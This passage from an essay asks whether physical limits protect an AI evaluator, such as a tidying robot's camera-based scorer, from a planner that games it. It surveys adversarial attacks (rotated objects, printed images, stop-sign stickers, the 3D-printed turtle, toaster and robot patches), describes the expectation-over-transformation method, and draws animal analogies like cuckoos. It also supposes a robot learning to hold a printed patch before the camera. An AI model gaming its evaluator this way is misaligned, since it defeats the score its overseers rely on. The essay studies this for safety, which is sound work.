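Another experiment in the essay counts against the idea that the attackers' patterns don't occur in ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misread them, relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network did well on normal images. The subtle patterns must therefore carry real information about what ordinary photographs show, even if they seldom outweigh the visible content unless an attacker alters the image.

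Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether the errors will persist and whether a strong optimizer can find them. Neither point settles whether a planner can trigger those errors by acting in the world. An image can look like a typical photograph even though no physical scene would produce it, as with the altered panda photo that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon. So Yudkowsky could be right about squiggles and the protective argument could still succeed, but only for errors as fragile as GoogLeNet's error on the panda.

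### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

A planner that acts in the world can produce only physically generated inputs, almost by definition. This limit protects an evaluator only if such inputs rarely fool it. In two experiments from the late 2010s, physically generated inputs easily fooled some classifiers.

Engstrom and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs that they rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to roughly 10% of their width and height. The classifier got 76% of the unaltered photographs right. Accuracy fell to 63% with one random rotation and shift per photograph, to 48% with the worst of ten random combinations, and to 31% with the worst of all 775 combinations on a grid. They altered the photographs on a computer, filling the uncovered corners with black, but a tilted camera would have a similar effect. Accuracy fell even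 further when they padded the images so that nothing was cut off, so losing the edges of the picture wasn't the cause.

None of these searches used a gradient. An attack that followed the gradient for 200 steps from a random start also left accuracy at 63%, no better than a single random try. The network's error rises and falls irregularly as the image turns, and the gradient leads only to the nearest small peak. Knowing the gradient is an enormous advantage when changing pixels, but it gave almost no advantage when there were only three numbers to choose, so a planner that can only try things out loses little without it. Defences against pixel attacks did not help either. On handwritten digits, a grid search cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 26% and cut the accuracy of a network trained to resist pixel changes to 1.2%.

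Alcorn and colleagues rotated the objects, using the 30 rendered 3D models described in the previous section. To check that poor graphics weren't causing the errors, they first showed the network the models from common angles. It classified 83% correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs. Starting from a pose that the network recognized, a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees around one axis was typically enough to cause an error. They also reproduced misclassified poses from photographs on the internet, so these errors occur outside the renderer too.

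An evaluator that misses the right label is unreliable, but a planner needs a particular wrong answer, the one that scores highly. The same team tested this by trying to produce, for each object, each of the 50 wrong labels it had received most often. For the median pairing of object and label, random search succeeded in 78% of trials and a search with estimated gradients in 92%. The network's confidence in the chosen label was usually modest, around 0.29 for random search and 0.41 with gradients. A planner that needed a score near 1, or a label outside those 50, would have had a harder time.

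Newer models do better, though turning or warping an image still reduces their accuracy. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and degrees of alteration. The nine in the main comparison correctly answered 85% to 91% of the questions in one test when the images were intact. Most mild alterations lowered accuracy by a point or less. But a mild "glass blur", which mimics frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging the image or warping it elastically lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Only three of the 42 other alterations, at their highest settings, did more harm than turning the image upside down. Larger models weren't reliably more robust.

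These figures come from an easier test than the older ones, which may explain why they look milder. Saxena and colleagues applied each alteration once, without searching for the worst version for each image, and that search accounted for most of the damage in the older experiment. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) states that leading vision transformers can still fail catastrophically on objects seen from unusual angles, though it cites earlier studies for this.

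The closest match to the tidying robot's evaluator is in *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models judge from images how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the camera viewpoint differed from the demonstration's. Prompting the models to reason about progress helped weak ones little and strong ones, such as GPT-5, only modestly. *PROGRESSLM* suggests that many of the models judge how similar two images look instead of working out how much of the task is done.

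### What noise and viewpoint remove

Some physical processes destroy fine tuning and others barely affect it. In the linear example, the attacker's coordinated shifts of 1/255 raised the score by 5.9. Suppose the camera then adds random noise to every value, with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five times the size of the shift. The noise typically changes the score by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08

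and the attack keeps nearly all of its effect. Moving the pattern by a single pixel does far more damage. Every shift then meets its neighbour's weight, and if neighbouring weights are unrelated, the gain drops to about 0.015, the same as for coin-tossing. Real image networks respond in similar ways to a pattern wherever it appears, so more of the effect should survive than this. Attackers can also design patterns to work from many angles, as Athalye and colleagues did with textures for 3D objects.

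Changes of viewpoint seem to protect an evaluator much better than noise does. The tidying robot's evaluator gets little of that protection because its camera is fixed to a wall. The only protection left is the robot's imprecision in placing things.

Coarse errors don't depend on fine tuning that physical imprecision could destroy. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, objects had to be carefully positioned for the networks to classify them correctly. The objects were rendered in bright, medium and dark light, and accuracy was about equally poor in all three. For the median object, nearly half of the most frequent labels, most of them wrong, were the same in every light. The errors were also shared across objects and networks. In 83% of one set of poses, the network misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. Two other classifiers also misclassified more than 99% of the poses that the first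 network got wrong with high confidence, and an object detector trained on different data got about three quarters of them wrong.

### Why the argument depends on fine tuning

The argument depends on the claim that fooling inputs are finely tuned. Physical limits rule out the speckled image that only an attacker could write, but they allow an overturned bus. A change of viewpoint disrupts a finely tuned pattern but not a coarse error. Physical limits and changes of viewpoint therefore protect an evaluator only to the extent that all its reachable errors are finely tuned. The network trained on the two spheres comes close to meeting that condition. The image classifiers of 2018 were nowhere near it, and the models of 2026 are probably somewhere in between.

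Developers could try to meet the condition by training the evaluator to avoid the coarse errors. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, and had it classify by voting over several rotated copies. Accuracy under grid search on ImageNet rose from 31% to 56%, still 20 points below the original network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Alcorn and colleagues retrained another classifier, AlexNet, on the ImageNet photographs plus adversarial poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still misclassified 89.2% of random poses of seven objects held out of training. A household robot can also pick up objects that its evaluator's developers never photographed, in positions they never considered.

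## Objects built to fool cameras

The argument that physical limits protect an evaluator assumes that sensor noise and changes of viewpoint destroy the fine adjustments that would fool it. From 2016 on, researchers tested this by printing objects designed to fool image classifiers and photographing them. Most knew every parameter of the network they attacked, but like a robot, they could affect its input only through what a camera recorded.

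### Between the object and the classifier

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the physical constraints on a pattern placed on an object. A printer can't produce every colour and gets others slightly wrong. The camera's distance and angle, the light and the weather all vary, and the object or lens may be dirty. The pattern must also be strong enough for the camera to register it. The attacker controls only the object, whereas most pixel attacks alter the background too.

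Some of these obstacles matter more than others. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a computer to distort adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of images that had fooled the network but were classified correctly after the distortion. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from two attack methods and fewer than 20% from another. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the most finely tuned images. Noise hardly mattered in the linear example, so that example is a poor guide to how well attacks on real networks survive a camera.

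### Printed photographs

In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial photographs on an office printer. They photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program then cropped and straightened each picture and passed it to Inception-v3, the network they had attacked. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each experiment and did nothing to help the adversarial patterns survive being printed and photographed.

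"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compares the "fast" one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with two attacks that take many small steps. The basic iterative attack only moves the image away from the right label, while the other moves it towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The results below are for changes of at most 16 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

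| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst through the camera. Its destruction rate rose to 87.5% when only images that the network misread with at least 80% confidence were chosen. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate relations between pixels, which printing and photographing break.

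For a planner, this is more reassuring than the paper's main finding that many adversarial examples survive. The only attack that aimed at a particular label, as a planner's attack would have to, was the most fragile. Even its 72.2% figure favors the attack, because a photo counted as a survivor if the network gave it any wrong label.

### Stop signs seen from a moving car

A car's camera views a sign from many distances as the car approaches, while the phone had stayed close to the page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how distance affects attacks on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects anywhere in a picture. They altered photographs of 100 stop signs, allowing large changes of up to 51 out of 255 with the fast method, and printed them on ordinary paper. From half a metre, the detector found 65% of the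 unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. From a metre and a half, the iterative attack had almost no effect, as the detector found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

Lu and colleagues fixed poster-sized versions of the altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector seldom misclassified them. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could respond correctly by taking a majority vote over many frames.

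But Lu and colleagues also found that the fast attack worked better from farther away against a separate traffic-sign classifier. At half a metre, the classifier recognized 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At a metre and a half, it recognized 7% and 30%, respectively. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser patterns, which can remain visible at distances where fine patterns disappear.

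No one had designed these attacks to work at more than one distance, either. Lu and colleagues noticed this and asked whether anyone could construct examples that fool a network under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

OpenAI responded within five days, according to Quartz, with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). The researchers agreed that standard adversarial examples are fragile, and showed that enlarging one by 0.2% weakened it. But they had also made a picture of a kitten that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles.

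### Optimizing over many views

The method behind the kitten is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe it in full and apply it to solid objects. The attacker chooses an altered pattern x′ to maximise

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the object's original colouring and x′ is the altered colouring, the only thing the attacker controls. Each t turns the colouring into a picture under one set of circumstances. For a solid object, these are the viewing angle, distance, lighting, printing errors and sensor noise. T is the probability distribution over the circumstances the attacker expects, and E is the average over T.

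P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the network gives to the attacker's chosen label y when it receives that picture. Because of the logarithm, a view in which the label gets a probability of 0.001 lowers the objective ten times as much as one in which it gets 0.5, so awkward angles where the attack fails weigh heavily in the optimization. The second term subtracts a penalty for visible change. It measures the difference d between the altered and the original object as the camera would record them under the same circumstances, in a colour space that roughly matches human perception. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

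Athalye and colleagues drew batches of 40 views and changed the object's colouring in the direction that improved the average over each batch. They could find that direction because, for a fixed view, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of the object's colours plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the network's output back through the picture to those colours.

In simulation, they tried 20 randomly chosen labels on each of 10 objects. On average, the network gave the chosen label in 83.4% of random views, though the rate was much lower for some of the 200 combinations. They then had two objects made on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and a baseball in 10. Many of the other labels were close to the target, such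 as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

That answered the question Lu and colleagues had asked, at least for classifiers. The test covered only two objects and one network, whose parameters the attackers knew, but a single turtle classified as a rifle is enough to show that a changing viewpoint doesn't remove every fooling input. The method guarantees nothing about views outside T, and if T is too wide, no solution exists. For example, no pattern works if the camera replaces every pixel with a random value.

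### What each extra view costs

The linear evaluator shows why robust patterns need larger changes. A pattern of changes of 1/255 raised its score by 5.9, but by only about 0.015 once the pattern had moved by one pixel. If the attacker expects the camera to be off by up to one pixel in any direction, the pattern may land in any of nine positions, and each value may be multiplied by any of nine weights. The attacker then does best to change each value in the direction given by the sign of the average of its nine weights. With random weights, this raises the score by about 1.6 in each position.

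If the pattern may land in a hundred positions, the gain in each falls to about 0.47. To get back to 5.9, the attacker must shift every value by 12.6/255, or 5% of its range. The required shift should grow more slowly for real networks, which are less sensitive to a pattern's position, but Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for their rendered objects, which had to work from every side, as for flat images that had to work despite only moderate turning, resizing and noise.

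### Glasses, stickers and a patch

Other attackers accepted visible changes from the start and confined them to a small area. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape recognition by a face-recognition network or pass for someone else. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount. They looked for one pattern that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer. They mostly attacked networks whose parameters they knew, though they also demonstrated black-box attacks.

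They also kept to printable colours by using a penalty that Eykholt and colleagues later adopted. For each colour in the pattern, the penalty multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, then sums these products. A printable colour contributes zero because one of its distances is zero. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, notes that an off-the-shelf printer could produce the frames. Boing Boing (2016) reported a cost of $0.22 a pair and "up to 100% success". Athalye and colleagues point out, however, that the wearer faced the camera head-on, so the pattern had to survive little change of angle.

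Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because a passing car sees them under widely varying conditions. Like Athalye's group, they optimized an average over many views, but they included real photographs of signs because a simulation may miss physical effects. They first searched the whole sign for a small set of changes that would reveal where the classifier was most vulnerable. Then they covered parts of those areas with black and white stickers shaped to look like graffiti.

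With the stickers in place, a classifier trained on American signs read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, from 5 to 40 feet. In video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of sampled frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misread the sign as a higher speed limit in 12 of 15 positions and 87.5% of frames. One sticker made Inception-v3 label a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 positions, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

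These rates count every picture in which the chosen label scored highest, even by a narrow margin. At 5 feet and an angle of 15 degrees, for example, "Speed Limit 45" scored 0.39 and "Stop" scored 0.30. A planner gains only the score itself, and actually tidying would easily score higher than 0.39. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it had during optimization. With random crops, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% for the first classifier and from 80% to 60% for the second.

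A detector has to find the sign for itself, which Lu's group discussed in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which gives a short history of the dispute, also says that the original stickers didn't fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did. The 2019 paper's own attack puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the object alone, which would suit a robot that can reach the lens.

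In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimized a single printable sticker to produce the label "toaster" in any scene. They maximized the label's average log-probability over random background images, positions, sizes and rotations, with no penalty for visible change. They optimized one version against five ImageNet networks at once. In a demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker next to the banana, the network classified the photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

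Brown and colleagues also compared the patch with a picture of an actual toaster, pasting each at random places into 400 images per size. The toaster picture did much worse. If "toaster" were the score, the honest route would be to show the camera a toaster, and the patch was both reachable and more effective than that. The patch had to be considerably larger to fool a network that the attackers hadn't used to optimize it. The printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

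### Whether a surviving pattern must be visible

Printed attacks became larger and coarser as they had to work under more conditions, and most became plainly visible. Visibility matters when a person may inspect the object, which is why Eykholt and colleagues imitated graffiti and Brown's group disguised some patches as tie-dye. An unsupervised planner faces no such inspection, so visibility may not deter it as it would a human attacker.

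The disadvantage of attacking through a physical object isn't fixed, either. For *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), researchers printed six ImageNet photographs with pixel changes of 2 to 16 out of 255, then photographed the prints with a phone and cropped the results. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The researchers computed the error from the new photographs, then corrected the digital image as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. The corrections gradually adapted to the distortions of that printer and camera, so closely that the images worked poorly when used directly as digital files.

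This suggests that changes in viewpoint account for much of the added difficulty of a physical attack, and more of it than printing and photographing the pattern. The test was small and kept the view nearly constant. A wall camera also has a constant view, and a robot that could see the camera's pictures would get the same kind of feedback after each attempt, though it would still need a way to make the pattern.

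### Moving the object and the lamp

Someone without a printer can still turn the object, move it or change the light. Zeng and colleagues also tested this weaker attacker, using a more realistic renderer than in their simulated attacks on surfaces and lighting described earlier. The attack could change 14 numbers: five for the lighting, and three each for the object's position, rotation and colour. This renderer didn't provide gradients, so the attack estimated them by trying small changes.

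Within the same number of steps, changing pixels fooled the network AlexNet on 99 of 102 images, while changing the 14 numbers fooled it on 14 images. For ResNet-34, the counts were 102 and 6. Another test used a network that answers questions about simple scenes of blocks and balls, and the attack could also move and recolour each object. Pixel attacks succeeded on 66 of 100 images and physical attacks on 22.

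This comparison comes closer than any other in this literature to measuring how much an actuator limit protects an evaluator. But these attacks were also penalized for visible change, and the ordinary objects in unusual poses discussed in the previous section did far more damage without that penalty. The counts therefore describe an attacker that has no printer and must also be subtle, whereas a planner without a printer may be free to make obvious changes.

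The combined effect of several changes wasn't always the sum of their separate effects. In one scene, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a change of colour caused a further drop of 26%. A robot that tests one action at a time would miss such a combination.

### Commercial cars and robots since 2025

Nearly all of these attacks targeted networks that academics had trained or downloaded. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security symposium NDSS in 2025, reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on sign recognition in commercial systems. Some published attacks fooled a particular function of certain systems every time. But the attacks didn't carry over well from system to system, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

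One likely reason is spatial memorization, a common feature of commercial systems. The name suggests that the system remembers where it has recognized a sign. If so, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must fool the system during the whole approach, because one correct reading undoes the attack. An attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there might need to fool it only for a moment. Lu and colleagues' proposal of voting over frames relies on the same kind of redundancy, which protects a system even when its network is easy to fool. An evaluator that scores only one picture at the end of a task lacks this redundancy.

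Robots are a more recent target. Many now run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In the trials described in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a printed patch made a real robot fail every task tested, although the attackers had no access to the model controlling it. The robot still failed in all three further trials with the patch in a different place. The trials were few, and the researchers judged them qualitatively from video. They also found the attack harder to transfer to physical robots than to simulated ones, because path smoothing and mechanical slack can partly compensate for a model's bad decision.

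Later work assumes the attacker has less access. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could see a robot's whole run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed patch using only a short opening stretch of the run. They report significantly lower task success in simulation and on real robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) places a patch on the objects a robot is handling and simulates perspective and objects passing in front of the patch during optimization. The paper optimizes the patch against one frozen model and reports that it also works on others, in tests covering five robot policies and four sets of tasks.

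These results show that patches remain a threat to current models, but they apply only indirectly to planners. The patches fool the network that controls the robot, not an evaluator. Making a robot fail is also easier than making an evaluator return a high score, because almost any disturbance of the right movement is enough. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) sets the harder goal of driving the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. The attacker may know the model's gradients, or may only be able to submit images and instructions and observe the predicted movements. In both cases, the attacker needs many scenes to optimize over and a printer to produce the patch.

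### What a planner would have to do without

Expectation over transformation, without its penalty for visible change, is nearly the same as what a planner does. If a sequence of actions replaces the paint and a world model replaces the renderer, the attacker's average over views becomes the planner's expected score (apart from the logarithm). A planner that accounts for noise and imprecision will therefore favour sturdy fooling inputs over fragile ones, even if nobody designed it to attack. The premise that physical processes destroy fine tuning is largely true of patterns computed for a single image, but not of patterns optimized to survive those processes.

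The evaluator is protected from the tidying robot mostly because the robot can only rearrange objects whose colours other people chose. Athalye's group could choose the colour of every point on a turtle and then print it. Most of the attackers also had white-box access. A planner may have this too, but to turn the gradient into motor commands it needs a world model that traces how each movement changes the picture. A falling blanket is much harder to model than paint on a rigid turtle.

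A robot doesn't have to make an object that fools a camera if one is already in the room. Brown and colleagues note that once somebody has computed a patch, anyone can download and print it. If a printed patch were lying on the living-room table, the robot would only have to pick it up and hold it in the camera's view, and it might learn by trial and error that doing so is to its advantage.

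## Eggs, mimics and illusions that fool animals and people

The people who printed the turtle and the stop-sign stickers had access to a network's parameters, a computer to search with and a printer. A cuckoo has none of these. It can affect another bird's brain only physically, such as by laying an egg or calling, yet small birds across Europe raise its chicks instead of their own.

A brain acts as an evaluator whenever it ranks what the animal senses, for example when choosing which egg to sit on or which insect to court. No designer decided what these rankings should track, so the natural standard for a mistake is a response that tends to leave the animal with fewer offspring. Biologists have found many inputs that fool animals by this standard. Some are supernormal stimuli, artificial or exaggerated objects that trigger a response more strongly than the natural object does.

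### Gull eggs and gull beaks

Baerends and Drent made a model egg that herring gulls found more attractive than one of their own. Davies (1999) reports in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* that the model was slightly larger than a real egg and more finely speckled.

Gull chicks make a similar mistake about beaks. A herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch near the tip, and its chicks peck at the patch. The biologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks model heads to find out which features made them peck. In 1950 he and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at its end than at a parent's beak. Hailman later cited their finding in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* when testing an extremely long, thin beak on another species.

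Carel ten Cate compared Tinbergen's accounts of the colour experiments and found that they drifted away from the original data over the years, according to an abstract reposted by Machteld (2013). Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues then repeated the experiments in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). According to a news report copied in *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, chicks preferred a black patch to a red one with Tinbergen's original design, but tended to peck more at red when each colour appeared equally often, so Tinbergen's conclusion was right even though his own data hadn't shown it.

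The correction concerns the patch's colour and doesn't affect the result with the striped rod, but it is still unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the beak from the angle at which a crouching hatchling first sees it. *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus* found little support for this and some evidence that chicks are born preferring food that is red, thin or white-striped, though it couldn't fully exclude another explanation.

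Both fooling inputs existed, and a person with paint could produce them. A person also did the search, by varying a feature and counting the responses. The fourth condition hardly applies, since the researchers wanted information and had no honest route to compare with. But Davies points out that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs. Cuckoo eggs may have evolved to exploit the same weakness that Baerends and Drent found by hand, though their size may simply reflect that cuckoos are much bigger than most of their hosts.

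### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981, two entomologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with a 375 ml beer bottle, though nobody had been searching for a way to fool them. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females.

The entomologists put four such bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of them had attracted beetles, and six males had mounted the glass. None left until the researchers removed it, according to the passage from their paper quoted in KUNC's *the love that dared not speak its name* (2013). One male held on while ants bit him. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the bottle's colour and to light reflected from small bumps in the glass, which resembles the reflection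 from a beetle's pitted surface, but four bottles are too few to show which cue mattered.

The bottle met the first two conditions, and its maker arrived at it by chance rather than by search. It counts against the idea that fooling inputs need fine tuning, because the maker was designing something to hold beer. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the jewel beetle family has about 15,000 species, people have made an enormous variety of objects, and nobody records the objects that beetles ignore. The maker also gained nothing from the beetles and so had no reason to make the bottle more attractive to them, whereas a planner rewarded for attracting beetles would have continued to do so.

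### The cuckoo's egg and the cuckoo's call

A cuckoo benefits from fooling the evaluator, which is the host bird. The female removes one egg from the host's nest and lays her own in its place in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches early and pushes the other eggs out, and the hosts then feed it for about five weeks.

The search for a cuckoo egg that fools hosts happens through natural selection. A cuckoo whose egg is thrown out leaves no descendants from that nest, so the kinds of egg that hosts accept become more common. Europe now has at least fifteen kinds of cuckoo egg. They match the hosts' eggs fairly well where hosts reject odd-looking ones, but not in the nests of dunnocks, which accept them. A dunnock will sit on a brown speckled egg among its own plain turquoise ones.

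The cuckoo chick is alone in the nest but has to get as much food as a whole brood. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, tested how it does this by putting other chicks into reed warbler nests. A single blackbird or song thrush chick did not get enough food, despite its large size. They then played recorded cuckoo calls beside a blackbird chick, and according to Times Higher Education, the warblers brought enough for a whole brood. The chick looked the same as before, so the extra food was due to the sound. A cuckoo chick calls unusually fast, which makes up for showing the parents one open mouth instead of several.

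Part of the search for signals that fool a host happens within a single cuckoo's life. Cuckoo chicks in dunnock nests call differently from those in reed warbler nests. Madden and Davies (2006), in *A host-race difference in begging calls of nestling cuckoos*, moved chicks between the two hosts and found that the difference develops through experience and isn't genetically fixed. Adult females exploit a different host response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played calls to oriental reed warblers, which left their nests more often for a female cuckoo's call than for a male cuckoo's or a dove's. The female's call may resemble a sparrowhawk's.

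The cuckoo meets all four conditions. Its honest alternative would be to build a nest and feed its own young, and the persistence of cuckoos suggests that cheating works at least well enough to sustain them.

### What it costs a host to be suspicious

Hosts defend themselves by learning what their own eggs look like and rejecting eggs that differ. But a bird that throws out suspicious eggs will sometimes throw out its own, and Davies calculates how much a reed warbler loses this way when cuckoo eggs closely match its own.

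A warbler's nest normally holds four eggs. If a cuckoo replaces one with its own, a warbler that accepts the cuckoo's egg loses its remaining three. A warbler that tries to reject the cuckoo's egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time and raises nothing. The other 70% of the time, it removes the right egg but breaks half an egg of its own on average, leaving 2.5. Its expected number of surviving eggs is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, the same mistakes reduce the expected number from 4 to about 3.6.

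| Warbler's policy | Own eggs left, no cuckoo egg | Own eggs left, cuckoo egg present |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject suspicious eggs | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos visit a fraction p of nests, rejecting is better when

1.75p + 3.6(1 − p) > 4(1 − p)

which holds once p exceeds about 19%. Across Britain the rate is about 6%, so a warbler does best to accept a good forgery. In experiments, reed warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56%.

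At one site, Wicken Fen, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% a decade or so later. Over the same period, the share of nests at which the warblers rejected badly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting how suspicious they were.

An evaluator can therefore stay exploitable because fixing the weakness would do more harm than the exploits do. The same trade-off applies to a tidiness score. A network that marks down every unusual room will catch some tricks, but it will also underrate unusual rooms that really are tidy.

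The hosts' defences are also narrow. Birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, reject few or no odd eggs. This suggests that brains lack this defence unless something has been exploiting them. Even the hosts that reject eggs never reject the common cuckoo's chick, although its mouth is much redder than their own chicks' and it grows to six times their weight. Hosts of some other parasites do reject nestlings, as *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* notes, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

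### Orchids that smell like insects

About a third of orchid species attract pollinators without rewarding them (Schiestl, 2005, *On the success of a swindle*). Most of these look like flowers that offer food. About 400 described species imitate female insects, and males pick up pollen while trying to mate with the flower.

Scent matters most in this deception. In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (2000) compared the orchid's scent with that of females of the bee species whose males pollinate it. They recorded which compounds in the scents made a male's antenna respond, then tested synthetic versions on live males. Blends of compounds called alkenes drew significantly more approaches and pounces than an odourless dummy. Alkanes, a related group, did no better than the dummy on their own, but the two groups together worked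 best.

The orchid already made these compounds as part of the waxy layer that keeps it from drying out, so selection could start with an existing scent and adjust the proportions. Some closely related orchids attract different insects with much the same compounds in different amounts. Selection can use only what the body already makes or can come to make through small changes, but that was enough to match the bee's own signal.

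The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* exaggerates traits of the female wasp it mimics. It attracts males with a single compound, producing up to 100 times as much of it as a female does, and its flower is larger than she is. Males prefer larger females and more scent, so the flower works as a supernormal stimulus.

It is harder to say whether deception works better than offering nectar. Deceptive orchids often produce much less fruit than rewarding ones. But when researchers added nectar to one deceptive species, bees stayed longer and carried more pollen between flowers of the same plant, which can lead to inbred seed. An insect that finds no reward tends to leave. In one orchid that sexually deceives male insects, 87% of pollinations were between different plants. Schiestl thinks this trade-off probably explains the low fruit set, but considers the reasons deception evolved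 still poorly understood.

Deception also becomes less effective with use. A male bee learns the scent of a flower that has fooled him and avoids it afterwards. Male wasps can't tell the Australian orchid's scent from a female's, so they avoid the places where the orchid grows. In theory, a mimic should therefore do best while it is rare. Bumblebees visiting an orchid with purple and yellow forms switched to the other colour after finding no nectar, which favoured the rarer form. But a later survey of natural populations of the same species found no such advantage, and neither did an experiment with painted flowers in another orchid. Unlike these insects, a frozen reward model doesn't learn from being fooled, so it keeps giving a trick the same high score however often it is used.

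### Why a crude copy is enough

A blackbird chick beside a loudspeaker looks nothing like four young reed warblers, and a beer bottle doesn't look much like a beetle. Both still trigger the animal's response because it depends on a few cues, such as the rate of calling or a reflection of the right colour. An exploiter only has to get those cues right, and calling faster means changing only one thing. The attacker in the linear example had to coordinate tens of thousands of values, which few bodies could do.

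The same narrowness limits how well an exploit works on other targets. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The calls didn't make the swallows bring more food, and the males brought less. A call that sounds like a whole brood to one species may be just a strange noise to another. The malware-editing agent described earlier had similar trouble with antivirus products it hadn't trained against.

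### The room that works from one viewpoint

Physical arrangements can fool people too. The Ames room, named after its inventor Adelbert Ames, looks rectangular through a peephole, but its back wall is slanted so that one far corner is much more distant than the other, and the floor and ceiling slope to match. Two people of equal height standing in those corners look like a giant and a dwarf.

Light from each point of the room reaches the peephole along a straight line. A single, motionless eye can detect the direction of that line but very little about its length. A builder can therefore start with an ordinary room and move any point closer or farther along its line without changing the view from the peephole. Suppose the near corner is 3 metres away and the far one 6. A person in the far corner fills half the visual angle of someone equally tall in the near corner, and looks half as tall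 because the corners seem equally distant.

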